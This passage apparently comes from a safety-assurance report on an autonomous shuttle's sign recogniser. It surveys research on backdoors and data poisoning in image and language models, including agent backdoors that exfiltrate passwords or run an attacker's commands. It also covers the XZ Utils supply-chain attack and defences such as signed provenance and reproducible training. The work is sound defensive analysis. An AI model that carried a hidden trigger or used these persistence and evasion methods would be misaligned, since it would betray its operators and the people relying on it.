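### How much survives fine-tuning

The experiments by Jin and colleagues come closest to the shuttle's case. The researchers planted a backdoor in ResNet-50, an image classifier pretrained on everyday photographs, to target developers who would adapt the model to aerial photographs. The trigger was meant to make the model output "parking lot". It did so on 0.01% of images before fine-tuning, and on 87% after the researchers fine-tuned every layer on clean aerial photographs. The fine-tuned model classified 93% of photographs without the trigger correctly. In the same test, four earlier attacks produced the attacker's label on between 2% and 22% of images.

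Unlike with BadNets, even a tester who knew the trigger would have found nothing wrong with the base model. Neural Cleanse flagged none of five backdoored base models and only one of five fine-tuned ones. For that model, the true target was not among the five labels it ranked as most suspicious. CLIP-Inspector, a specialised scanner, flagged all five backdoored models of the one type it is made for.

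The attacker has to guess what the builder will use the model for. A backdoor prepared with one collection of aerial photographs still worked 87% of the time after fine-tuning on a different collection. But a backdoor prepared with photographs of house numbers worked only 0.04% of the time after fine-tuning on handwritten digits. The need to guess gives the shuttle little protection, since road signs follow published standards and anyone can download pictures of them.

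Some builders leave the base model's weights unchanged and train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. In a single run that trained an adapter with only 2.5% of the parameters, Jin and colleagues measured a 55% success rate for the backdoor. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) tested another image model, whose backdoor kept a 94% success rate after fine-tuning on 30,000 clean photographs.

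Results for language models vary more. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to input length and makes the model reveal its confidential instructions. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so the usual acceptance test would not have exposed the backdoor.

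Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether a backdoor survives two stages of clean training. The trigger made software-repair agents send a file of passwords to an attacker. Fine-tuning on examples of good work cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns rewards for solving tasks, then left the rates at 20% and 8%. When the researchers prepared the backdoor in advance to resist fine-tuning, the final rates were 76% and 36%.

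Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore a real obstacle only to backdoors whose makers didn't plan for it, and an assessor can't tell whether to expect an attacker who did. Retraining a model specifically to remove a backdoor is a separate defence with its own evidence.

### Distillation and pruning

A supplier might compress a camera recogniser so that it can run on a small computer in the vehicle. One method is distillation, which trains a small "student" model to copy a large model's answers. If the student is trained only on images without the backdoor's trigger, the large model's answers never include the backdoor behaviour, so the student has no examples of it to copy.

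Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, measured the effect with ResNet-50 as the large model and ResNet-18 as the student:

| Trigger | Success in the large model | Success in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Added patch, as in BadNets | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| Faint overlay | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Artificial reflection | 97.7% | 0.8% |
| Slight warping | 99.98% | 0.09% |
| Patch pattern common in ordinary photographs | 99.95% | 96.2% |
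| Frequency pattern common in ordinary photographs | 100% | 96.7% |

The last two triggers survive distillation because clean photographs already contain them, so the student learns from the large model's wrong answers. Their presence in clean photographs also makes them easier to notice. The researchers gave false labels to the 3% to 5% of training images that contained the pattern, and the large model lost 2.1 to 3.6 points of accuracy. A trigger this common would appear early in any road test.

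An attacker may be able to avoid this trade-off. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) first distilled six language models with existing backdoors, and the trigger worked less than 6% of the time in every student. They then built triggers from several words that are each common but rarely appear together. With these triggers, students answered harmful requests up to about 60% of the time, compared with about 10% to 20% for students of clean models without a trigger. For image classifiers, *BackWeak* (2025) reports success rates above 96% in students, using a trigger designed for the purpose.

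Pruning also shrinks a model, by removing neurons that ordinary inputs seldom activate. When Jin and colleagues pruned their backdoored ResNet-50 before fine-tuning it, the trigger's final success rate was 60% instead of 87%.

### The 250-document study

Base models learn from data that many strangers can add to. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a few bad documents among billions of good ones would have much effect.

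In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They usually used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models got more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, a harmless behaviour the researchers chose because they could measure it without fine-tuning.

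The measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the text. Further experiments, including some on fine-tuning, gave the same result. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

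The study weakens one argument that a supplier might offer, that the base model's dataset is too large for any one contributor to matter. But it doesn't show that 250 documents can plant a dangerous behaviour in a finished product. The largest model tested was small by current standards, and the researchers measured the gibberish before the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. They also didn't test image models.

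Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful behaviour and included the later training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents contained, to make an agent run an attacker's command. All the later training used clean data. The trigger was either a rare string of characters or a file path containing a certain company's name. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts succeeded:

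| Parameters | Rare string | File path with the company's name |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

The attacks' success rate was low right after pretraining and rose during clean fine-tuning, because the base model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. The 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks with the poison and 58.3% without it. Some attacks on the largest model still succeeded when the researchers cut the poison to 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens. The 250-document study used a similar amount.

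### Cases outside the laboratory

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An attacker can hide malicious code in a model file so that it runs when someone loads the model. Malware scanners look for such code. An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the weights, which contain no code for a scanner to find.

Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that attackers put malicious code into two releases of a Microsoft AI package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, and that the code stole login credentials for cloud services. The code was not in a model file, but stolen credentials could let a thief into the storage where a company keeps its model weights.

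There are almost no publicly confirmed cases of an attacker planting a backdoor in the weights of a model that other people then used. Microsoft named no such case when it announced a scanner for this threat. Public repositories do contain backdoored weights, but the known examples include research demonstrations, such as a model that De Muri and colleagues downloaded from Hugging Face for their tests. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* and Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues' *Trained to betray* warned that tampered weights and training data can plant backdoors in AI agents, though other agents can help find suspicious weight edits. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use the weight-editing technique.

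The lack of known cases is some reassurance, but less than it would be for a fault with obvious symptoms. If 50 models in use had backdoors and each had a 1% chance of discovery, there would still be about a 60% chance that nobody had found any of them. There may also be few cases because attackers prefer stolen passwords, which they can use immediately.

### What carries over to the shuttle

Suppose the supplier sells a recogniser trained on signs from many countries, and the operator's engineers fine-tune it on signs from their own town. The supplier's test reports describe the model before fine-tuning.

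| Supplier's evidence | Value for the adapted model |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and failure-free miles | Supports a prior for accidental failures; the count of clean miles starts again |
| Robustness proof | None for the whole network, because the proof concerns the old weights |
| Scan that found nothing | Weak, because fine-tuning can activate a backdoor |
| Scan that found a working trigger | Strong grounds for suspicion until tests on the adapted model show otherwise |
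| Records of who trained the model and on what data | Still valid for the original weights; the operator must add its own |

The engineers therefore have to repeat the tests and scans on the adapted model, because an inherited backdoor can still be dangerous even if fine-tuning has made it unreliable. If a sticker now worked 7% of the time instead of 90%, one stickered stop sign on the five-mile loop would still cause 0.2 × 0.07 × 0.01 = 0.00014 dangerous failures per mile, or one about every 7,100 miles. Multiplying by the 1.1% probability of a backdoor from the Bayesian example gives an expected rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, about 140 times the limit of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

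Several questions about the base model remain, and the supplier may have to pass them on to whoever it got the model from:

- Which exact file did the supplier start from, and could anyone have changed it between its release and the download?
- Who trained it, and who could add to its training data?
- Which layers did fine-tuning change, and who recommended freezing the others? In the attack by Yao and colleagues, the recommendation came from the attacker.
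- Do any of the shuttle's other learned components come from the same base model?
- Can the supplier provide the original weights?

Signed origin records can support some of the answers. Pogorelec reports that reliably detecting edited weights requires comparing them with the unmodified version. That comparison can reveal tampering after the base model's release, but not a backdoor already present at release.

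## The XZ Utils backdoor and what it teaches

Few cases of backdoors in model weights are public, so the best-documented comparison comes from ordinary software. In early 2024, an attacker put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a free set of programs and libraries for compressing files. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used versions of Linux, relied on XZ Utils.

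The attacker targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ Utils itself, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions had modified OpenSSH to report to systemd, the program that starts services. The systemd library in turn loaded the compression library from XZ Utils, so code hidden in a compression tool could run inside the login program.

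### How the backdoor got in

A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first patch on October 29, 2021, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). The project's only maintainer, Lasse Collin, was an unpaid volunteer. Between April and June 2022, two other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over control. By the end of that year, Jia Tan could change the public source code directly.

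*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) analyses the project's history, including 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the source). Only eight contained malicious code. Jia Tan worked mostly on documentation and translations, which built credibility without attracting much scrutiny.

The backdoor had two parts. On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added its main code to the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The other part was an altered build script that extracted the code from those files. Freund (2024), who disclosed the attack in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that this script was only in the release packages. Jia Tan published the first of these packages, version 5.6.0, on February 24. Collin, writing as Larhzu in *xz backdoor*, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the packages, and says the disguised files are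 harmless without the script.

Once installed, the backdoor waited for a login attempt that contained a command signed with the attacker's private key. If the signature was valid, the server ran the command without requiring a login. Otherwise it behaved normally. The signature had to cover the key that identifies the server, so a command recorded on one server would not work on another. In an early analysis reposted by Patrakov (2024), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded that nobody could write a reliable scanner to find affected servers over the network unless the backdoor turned out to have a bug.

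The public record of the vulnerability, CIRCL's *CVE-2024-3094* (2024), includes an April 2, 2024 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists the technical impact as "total" and exploitation as "none".

### How Andres Freund found it

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, disclosed the backdoor on March 29, 2024, 34 days after the release of version 5.6.0. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), he says the popular story that he became suspicious because logging in took half a second too long is a myth.

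Freund was measuring a change that slowed PostgreSQL by 1% or 2%, so he needed the computer to be otherwise idle. He noticed that OpenSSH was using bursts of processor time, although it was only rejecting stray login attempts from the internet. A profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, showed that the time was going to the compression library. Refusing a login took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it, and this difference later became a quick way to tell whether the backdoor was active.

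Automated testing did contribute to the discovery. A few weeks before Freund found the backdoor, a memory-checking tool called Valgrind gave an odd warning during PostgreSQL tests, but he had to travel and stopped looking into it. He told the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024) that he might not have investigated OpenSSH without that warning. He also wrote in *A backdoor in xz* (andresfreund, 2024) that the discovery "Really required a lot of coincidences".

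Both symptoms came from flaws in this particular backdoor. It searched slowly through the server's memory when OpenSSH started, and it relied on a wrong assumption about how that memory was arranged. In version 5.6.1, Jia Tan had already tried to fix the second flaw, and he might have fixed the first with more time. The discovery is therefore weak evidence about the chance of catching a better-made backdoor.

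### Tests and fuzzing

A functional test of OpenSSH checks that it admits authorised users and refuses everyone else. In Freund's example, the backdoored server refused an unknown user with the same message as before. The XZ Utils tests also processed the disguised files, because the test script tries to decompress any file whose name fits a pattern, as Collin later explained in his review on Tukaani, the project's website. Freund had thought that no test used them.

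The developers of XZ Utils and OpenSSH could have tested their own software thoroughly without running the backdoor. It entered the library only when someone built a package for a distribution such as Debian or Fedora, and it reached OpenSSH only through the distributions' modifications. It also stayed inactive in some situations that suggested an investigation, such as when Freund started the server by hand.

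A timing test on the finished system could have caught the backdoor. On Freund's machine, the time to refuse a login rose by 170%, so the system would have failed a test that allowed that time to double at most.

The most useful test warning came from Valgrind, which on March 4 began reporting errors in the backdoor's entry point to users of Red Hat's distributions. The person trusted to explain the errors was Jia Tan, the attacker. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Jia Tan published a misleading fix on March 8 and changed the backdoor files the next day to remove the real cause. Jia Tan said the new files would be easier to reproduce.

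Google's OSS-Fuzz service tested XZ Utils by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of random or damaged inputs to see whether it crashes. In July 2023, Jia Tan asked the service to switch off a feature that the backdoor would later need. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a bot labelled the request as ready to merge because Jia Tan was a listed contact with a history of contributions. The request was also plausible because the feature was incompatible with the fuzzer.

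Leaving the feature on would probably not have exposed the backdoor, because an ordinary build from the public source didn't contain it. Fuzzing the finished OpenSSH package might have caused a revealing crash. But to make the backdoor run a command, a random input would have had to contain a valid signature.

### Code review

The altered build script was not in the public source, so someone who read every line of that source would not have found it. They would have found unreadable test files, which are normal for a compression library. According to a note written long before Jia Tan arrived, many of these files were made by hand and had no better source code than the files themselves. Lins and colleagues suggest storing the commands that generate test files instead of the files, so that reviewers would have something they could read.

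Code review also failed to catch a malicious change in plain view. In late February 2024, a full stop added to a build file disabled the detection of Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. The project's records list Collin as the committer, and *Timeline of the xz open source attack* suggests that he probably overlooked the full stop.

Even after the attack, reviewers disagreed about which changes had been part of it. One change added an instruction to keep the build script out of the public repository. Lins and colleagues consider it essential preparation for the attack, but the review on the Tukaani website calls it correct because the script is one of several files that the build tools add automatically.

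### Rebuilding the release

A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Lins and colleagues point out that reproducibility alone would not have revealed the backdoor. Two people who started from the same tampered release package could have produced identical copies of the backdoored library.

The necessary check was to compare the release package with the public source. This is hard because release packages often contain generated files that the public source lacks. In a preliminary study of 61 Debian packages, Lins and colleagues found that only 10 used the archive generated automatically from the public source, while 42 used separately prepared archives or another distribution channel. They couldn't identify the exact origin of the code in the other nine.

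Before the release of version 5.4.5, Collin noticed odd ownership and permission data in Jia Tan's package, so he built his own copy and compared the two. The contents were fine, so he let the release go ahead. The same comparison for version 5.6.0 would probably have exposed the altered script. Freund made a similar comparison by accident when he built the library from the public source and the backdoor disappeared. At first, this misled him into thinking the problem was in Debian's package.

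### Vetting the maintainer

Jia Tan would have passed any vetting based on past work, having submitted a first patch almost 28 months before adding the first backdoor files. Przymus and Durieux conclude that a malicious contributor this patient is hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic honest one. A record of good contributions, like a record of miles driven without failure, is much better evidence about accidental mistakes than about deliberate harm.

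One clue was that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared elsewhere online, even in leaked data, but the same could be true of a volunteer who cared about privacy. An identity check might have stopped an invented person, but Lins and colleagues warn that attackers could steal a real identity, or bribe or blackmail its owner.

### How far the comparison with learned components goes

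The XZ case shows that real attackers build backdoors that only a key holder can use. The signature triggers of Goldwasser and colleagues also require a secret key, unlike a trigger such as a yellow square, which anyone can copy.

Trusted insiders are a danger here too, both at the shuttle's supplier and among contributors to the software the supplier uses. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, by Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, describes attacks in which harmless-looking code makes the resulting model less robust.

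The supplier could also show the assessor clean code and data but deliver weights from a different training run. This resembles the mismatch between the XZ source and its release package, but is harder to check. Engineers can compare two build scripts line by line, but confirming that the delivered weights came from the code and data shown requires reproducible training or trustworthy records of the original run.

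Once Freund had found the suspicious library, other engineers could analyze its instructions, and Valsorda described the signature check about a day after the disclosure. Weights contain no comparable instructions to read, although having a clean version for comparison can help a lot. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) cites an experiment with small language models in which a reviewer had to pick the backdoored model from a pair. The reviewer was right for all 17 pairs, which has about a 1 in 131,000 chance of happening by guessing. When it judged each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models. The shuttle's assessor usually has no clean version for comparison either.

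The symptoms that exposed the XZ backdoor might not occur in a recogniser. A typical image network performs the same sequence of calculations for every picture, so a backdoor in its weights need not cause a delay. It would not cause memory errors for Valgrind to report either, and its first visible symptom may be a misread sign. Timing is more useful against separate code attached to the network, such as the slow signature checker built by Ngo and colleagues.

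Recovery would also be harder with a learned component. Debian's developers returned to an older version of XZ Utils on March 28, 2024, the day Freund privately warned them. Collin reviewed Jia Tan's changes one by one and published clean releases on May 29. The shuttle's operator could also restore an older recogniser, but nobody could confirm it was clean by reading its weights.

### Lessons from the case and lessons added later

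The attack shows that an authorised maintainer can be the attacker and that a correctly signed package can differ from its public source, but it doesn't show which remedies would work. In his statement, Collin promises an article about what people can learn from the attack but says it is taking much longer than expected. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Freund gives the modest advice to be curious about anomalies and wary when people pressure a maintainer to give up control.

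Most of the broader recommendations came from commentators. Lins and colleagues discuss better funding, identity checks, peer review and public logs of releases, but describe their analysis as speculative and expect other routes of attack to remain. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes review by several parties and public logs of signatures. A second reviewer might have caught the altered script, but a signature log alone would only have recorded that Jia Tan, an authorised signer, had signed the backdoored release.

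Lins and colleagues think the security community must assume that other attacks of similar sophistication are under way. Freund is less pessimistic, because he thinks only about ten projects offer an attacker so much access to so many machines, and people now examine those projects more closely. One discovered case can't settle how common such attacks are. Applying the case to learned components requires a further inference, since the attack did not involve one.

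A change unrelated to finding backdoors might have stopped the attack. On February 29, 2024, a developer proposed that the systemd library stop linking to the compression library, as part of a general effort to reduce dependencies. The project accepted the change on March 5, but the distributions had not yet adopted it when Freund found the backdoor. In April, Solar Designer (2024) reported in Freund's email thread that OpenSSH's developers had removed the need for the systemd library. The equivalent for the shuttle would be to limit the harm that one misread sign can cause, which helps even if nobody detects the backdoor.

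## Provenance, reproducible training and attested pipelines

Every check on the finished recogniser so far could miss some kind of backdoor. An assessor can also ask for evidence of the model's provenance, which is how the supplier made it. Full provenance covers the data, the code, the random seeds, the training run and every later change. With enough of this evidence, an assessor could rule out whole routes of attack without finding a trigger.

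### Signatures and build records

The easiest evidence to provide is a digital signature on the model. In April 2025, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a library for signing models, built with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer. The format became a specification two months later, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The signing program computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. It then signs the list of hashes, which can cover datasets as well as weights. The shuttle's operator recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. This works for a model of any size and takes little more time than reading the files once.

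A valid signature shows that the key holder signed exactly these files. Checking it would reveal changes a thief made to the weights on their way to the shuttle, but not changes a dishonest engineer at the supplier made before signing. The XZ Utils attacker, for example, signed the backdoored packages.

Google (2023) had already pointed out that signing can't answer every question about a model, and proposed adding SLSA, a set of levels for software supply chains. For a learned component, the "build" in these levels would be the training run. The levels of SLSA's *Build* track differ in how hard the build record is to forge:

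| Level | What the customer gets | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build ran | Against mistakes; anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | A record that a hosted platform generates and signs | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | The same, from a hardened platform that keeps its signing keys away from the build steps | Against tampering during the build, including by insiders |

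At SLSA level 3, an engineer who trained one model could not sign a record describing another without breaking into the platform. But the engineer could still put a backdoor into the code or data that the record names. The SLSA specification says it has no solution for a malicious producer of closed-source software, and the shuttle's supplier might be one. It also rates each product separately from its dependencies, so a level 3 fine-tuning run can start from a base model that has no record.

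### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum list for AI systems. It includes hashes of the model and its datasets, the origin of the data, how the data was labelled, and any earlier model that the producer fine-tuned. A supplier who filled it in honestly would answer several of the questions about the shuttle's base model. The list is voluntary, though, and has no entry for random seeds. The working group says that a bill of materials is not enough without other security tools.

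Software can generate an AI bill of materials with little effort, but only from information that somebody has written down. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated them for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Only 39% named a dataset, and 25% gave training settings. An operator paying a supplier can require more complete documentation.

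A list that looks complete may still be false. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that the two main formats for these lists record a model's lineage without cryptographically verifying it. A supplier could name the official dataset and leave out an extra folder of images showing stop signs with stickers on them. Somebody has to repeat the training to check the list against the weights.

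### Getting the same weights twice

If an auditor reruns the training from the listed data, code and seeds and gets exactly the delivered weights, the list is very probably accurate. An undeclared folder of images or a later edit to the weights would almost certainly have caused a mismatch.

The obstacle is again rounding, which differs between chips, and training magnifies the differences. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, ran the same training on three types of NVIDIA chip, with the same software and random seed. Only runs on the same type of chip produced the same model. With ordinary tools, runs can differ even on a single type of chip. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), post-training runs with the same base model, seed and division of work among chips did not match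 bit for bit.

Early schemes accepted approximate matches. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. A verifier retrains from one checkpoint to the next and accepts the result if the weights are close enough to the saved ones. Honest trainers need this tolerance, but dishonest ones can use it to invent a false training history, and several later studies showed how to fool the scheme.

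In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a method for checking a trainer's claims about the training data. A model tends to do unusually well, for a while, on examples it has just seen, so a verifier can test whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data the trainer claims to have just used. Srivastava and colleagues say the method resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning, but applies only to supervised learning and depends on this effect, which may not always occur.

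Neither scheme is well suited to finding backdoors. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that both give only probabilistic assurance and could miss a backdoor planted with a few examples. A handful of poisoned images among millions may change the weights by less than rounding error does in an honest training run.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore aimed for an exact match. They calculated with 64-bit numbers and rounded the output of each layer to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between chips. Values close to a rounding boundary can still round differently on different chips. If one chip gets 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. So the trainer records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

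The method produced identical weights on all three types of chip when training ResNet-50 (23 million weights) and when fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 (117 million). Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding records for ResNet-50 took up at least 91 megabytes per training step, or about 7 terabytes over the full 100 passes through 50,000 small photographs.

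If the auditor's weights differ from the trainer's, the two can find where their training runs diverged without comparing every checkpoint. Each hashes its checkpoints, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash is left. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes for the two halves of the run, then repeat the comparison within the earlier half that differs. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten rounds identify the first segment where the runs disagree, which a judge can rerun.

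The rounding record gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. For ResNet-50, the auditor had to copy about 25 rounding choices per step, or about two million over the run. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this freedom isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, because every step must still use the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work. In their tests, coarser rounding removed the problem because the auditor then had nothing to copy.

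By 2026 the method had reached larger models. OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights from the company Gensyn, appears to be the largest whose every training step outsiders can replay bit for bit on different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues avoided the need for rounding records by making every supported chip do the same arithmetic. Their library adds numbers in a fixed order, treats extremely small values as zero, and calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position. The order of the training data depends on the seed and the file lists, not on how many machines share the work, so an auditor can replay one step of a large run on a single ordinary computer.

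Fixing the arithmetic so that repeated training runs give identical results slows training. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of a widely used component of language-model training lowers throughput by up to 37.9%, and describes a faster version. It adds that deterministic training is becoming standard in industry. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility for large models a tractable engineering problem. Its main example is an 8-billion-parameter model that gave identical answers in 1,000 runs, but producing answers is much simpler than training.

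Repeating the training is quite feasible for a camera recogniser about the size of ResNet-50. The larger obstacle may be commercial, because the auditor needs the supplier's images and code. An independent auditor bound by confidentiality could do the work, but the operator would then have to trust the auditor.

### Why the random numbers need their own check

An exact rerun of training can still reproduce a backdoor if the trainer tampered only with the random numbers, as in the white-box constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues and by Bogdanov and colleagues. An auditor who reused the supplier's random numbers would get a network that matches the supplier's exactly, including the backdoor.

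If the supplier declares a short seed and a public random-number generator, anyone can easily check the starting weights, before any training, by regenerating them and comparing them with the supplier's. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* describes such a check on published models. Starting weights from any other seed the researchers tried matched only at positions where every model starts with the same value. This check would catch a supplier who wrote a hidden pattern directly into the starting weights, but not one who tried thousands of seeds and kept a model with a convenient weakness.

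Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies:

1. The client supplies the random numbers.
2. The trainer proves that it sampled them fairly.
3. A group of servers produces them jointly by a coin-flipping protocol, which works unless all the servers are dishonest.

For the shuttle, the operator could draw a seed after the supplier had fixed the code and data. If the supplier worried that the operator might cheat, the two could generate the seed jointly with a regulator. Each of the three picks a long random number and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are public, they reveal the numbers and combine them into a seed. The hashes prevent anyone from changing their number after seeing the others, and one honest participant is enough to make the seed random. The last to reveal could still refuse after working out the result, so a refusal should count as a failed audit rather than a reason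 to start again.

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that proving correct training takes the trainer considerably more work than the training itself. They see a more serious problem in that their remedies, which fit a client who specifies the training and only rents computers, are much harder to apply when the provider also supplies the expertise. The shuttle's supplier does provide that expertise, and it has probably finished its model before the operator gets involved, when it is too late to choose a seed for the training run. The operator would have to pay for a new run, then test the new model from the beginning.

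### Rerunning only part of the training

An auditor who can't repeat the whole training run can rerun a random sample of it. Suppose the supplier divides the run into 1,000 segments and publishes a hash of the weights at each boundary. The auditor chooses 50 segments at random, reruns each from its starting weights and compares the results. The auditor must choose the segments after the supplier publishes the hashes, or the supplier could cheat only in the segments that nobody will check.

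If the auditor reruns a fraction f of the segments and the supplier altered k of them, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Altered segments | Rerun 5% | Rerun 14% | Rerun 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% | 50% |
| 20 | 64% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 59 | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The 5% audit works well against a trainer who mixes undeclared data into the whole run. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random over the 1,000 segments, about 221 segments would contain at least one, and the audit would almost certainly check one of those. But a trainer who edits the weights once, between two checkpoints, alters only one segment and has a 95% chance of escaping detection. The auditor should always check the first and last segments and compare the delivered file with the final hash, since these are obvious places for a single edit, but a careful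 attacker would then choose a segment in the middle.

If the assessor's 1% probability of a backdoor came entirely from single edits, passing the 5% audit would lower it only to 0.95%. Lowering it to six in a million, the level needed for the permanently stickered stop sign, would require rerunning 99.94% of the segments. Sampling may deter a supplier with a reputation to lose, but the safety case needs a full rerun.

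Donaghy and colleagues propose splitting a full rerun among many volunteers, each of whom checks individual steps. Someone would have to assign the steps, because if volunteers picked them at random, about 37% would remain unchecked after as many checks as there are steps. Dishonest volunteers could also approve steps they had never rerun, so each step needs at least one honest checker.

### Attested hardware

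With attestation, the chip that does the training signs a record of it, so nobody has to repeat the work. Some processors, including NVIDIA's H100, can run a program in an area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip holds a secret key certified by its manufacturer. It can hash the code and data it loads, then use this key to sign a statement linking those hashes to the hash of the finished weights. The assessor checks the signature without needing to see the supplier's images.

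Erfan and colleagues mention several such research tools, including Atlas, which records a model's history using protected hardware and public logs, and AICert, which ties the training settings and dataset hashes to the resulting model. Sun and Evans (2026), of Dell, said in October that AI models remained outside the established provenance frameworks. They presented a working pipeline that combines hardware attestation with signed records and detects unverified or out-of-order stages. Their summary gives no model size. Attestation has no fixed limit on model size, because the chip signs hashes instead of proving every calculation, but every chip used in the training has to take part.

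Srivastava and colleagues report that training inside protected hardware is slower. A more serious weakness, they write, is that an attacker who extracts the key from even one chip can sign a false statement about any training run, so clients lose all the security guarantees. An assessor who accepts an attestation no longer has to trust the supplier's account of the run, but does have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the people who issue its certificates and the physical security of the hardware.

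### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. It lets a trainer convince an auditor that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data used in it. The trainer publishes a commitment to the training data and weights, which fixes them without disclosing them, and then proves that running the training procedure on that data produces those weights.

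Such a proof could even help answer questions about hidden data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a scheme in which auditors can later request calculations on the committed data and weights. The shuttle's assessor might ask how many images labelled "speed limit" a trusted classifier would identify as stop signs.

Proving a training run takes too much computation for most models, since the proof has to cover every step of a long calculation. Early systems handled only simple statistical models such as logistic regression. A later one, Kaizen, proved single training steps of a simplified image classifier, VGG-11, with 10 million weights. Srivastava and colleagues put the proving time at 22 minutes per step, while Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, put it at about 15. Even at 15 minutes per step, proving one pass through 50,000 images in batches of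 16 would take about 33 days. An exact rerun with the rounding method took about six seconds per step.

Liang and colleagues made proofs practical for larger models by leaving training out of the proof. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model does on them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

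This tamper-proof acceptance test stops a supplier from swapping models between the test and delivery, but it can't reveal a dormant backdoor. The proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to integers, so it may not hold exactly for the model in the shuttle.

### Honest records of poisoned training

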